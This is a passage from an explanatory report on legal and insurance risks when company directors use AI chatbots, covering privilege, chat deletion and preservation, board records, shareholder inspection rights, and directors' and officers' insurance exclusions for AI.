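Neither ruling would help protect most AI chats about strategy, because a chief executive who asks whether to buy a competitor is not seeking a lawyer's advice or preparing for a trial. If he pastes in the company lawyer's memo on competition law, the memo may also lose its protection. Goodwin recommends using AI on legal matters only at a lawyer's direction and within a business account with confidentiality terms. These precautions improve the company's position but do not guarantee protection, since higher courts have yet to settle the matter.

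Deleting a chat may not remove it. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, though the order did not cover business customers with enterprise agreements. Deletion can also look like an attempt to hide something, as the missing ChatGPT logs did at Krafton. Goodwin advises companies to delete chats on a fixed schedule and stop deleting them as soon as they expect litigation.

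The log can help either side. A shareholder might use it to show that a director asked only for arguments in favour of a deal. The times on the messages could show that she spent four minutes on a 300-page paper. A director could use a log to show that she asked about the target's debts, found a mistake in the answer and raised it with the finance director.

Lawyers disagree about how detailed board records should be. Goodwin warns that more detail does not always give more protection, and wants approved minutes to be the only official record of a meeting. Keeping a full transcript as well invites the accusation that someone tidied up the minutes. But Nelles and colleagues credit Boeing's detailed records of board reporting with helping to defeat the claim. Goodwin and Nelles's firm both advise companies, so this is not a disagreement between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers.

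They have different kinds of records in mind. Boeing's papers showed management reporting problems and responding to them, while a transcript captures every half-formed remark. The decision record described earlier is closer to Boeing's papers. A chat on its own may show bad advice without showing that anyone corrected it.

Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect some of a Delaware company's records. Since the law changed in 2025, these have mostly been formal documents such as minutes and board papers. They would usually include a board paper drafted by AI, but not a chief executive's private chat with an AI. If the lawsuit gets past its early stages, the shareholder can demand far more, including the chat.

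### What insurance covers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for legal defence and many settlements. It normally covers a director who made an honest mistake, and a policy that does not mention AI would probably treat a mistaken decision based on AI advice like any other mistake. These policies generally insure individual people and the company, so the humans who voted with an AI director like SKAI would be insured, but SKAI would not.

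Some insurers want to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion, for policies that include directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, of claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could remove cover for a lawsuit over a takeover if a finance analyst had used a chatbot to draft one table in the board paper. There appear to be no public figures on how many companies have accepted such wording and no reported rulings on its scope.

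In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage. A company could have such an exclusion and still have full directors and officers (D&O) cover for AI-assisted decisions.

Insurers have also begun to ask about AI before they offer cover. There is no standard questionnaire, but a company can expect questions about which AI tools it uses, who oversees them, whether the board has a policy, and what the company has told investors about AI. If the company misdescribed its risks, the insurer may be able to dispute a claim. Most of the public companies in Deloitte's survey did not know whether their directors used AI, and a company in that position cannot safely tell an insurer that they do not.

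Before renewing a policy, the company can have its broker ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would cover a shareholder lawsuit over a board-approved acquisition that an AI system had helped to value. If the insurer says no, the directors can negotiate the exclusion or look for another insurer before they vote on such a deal.
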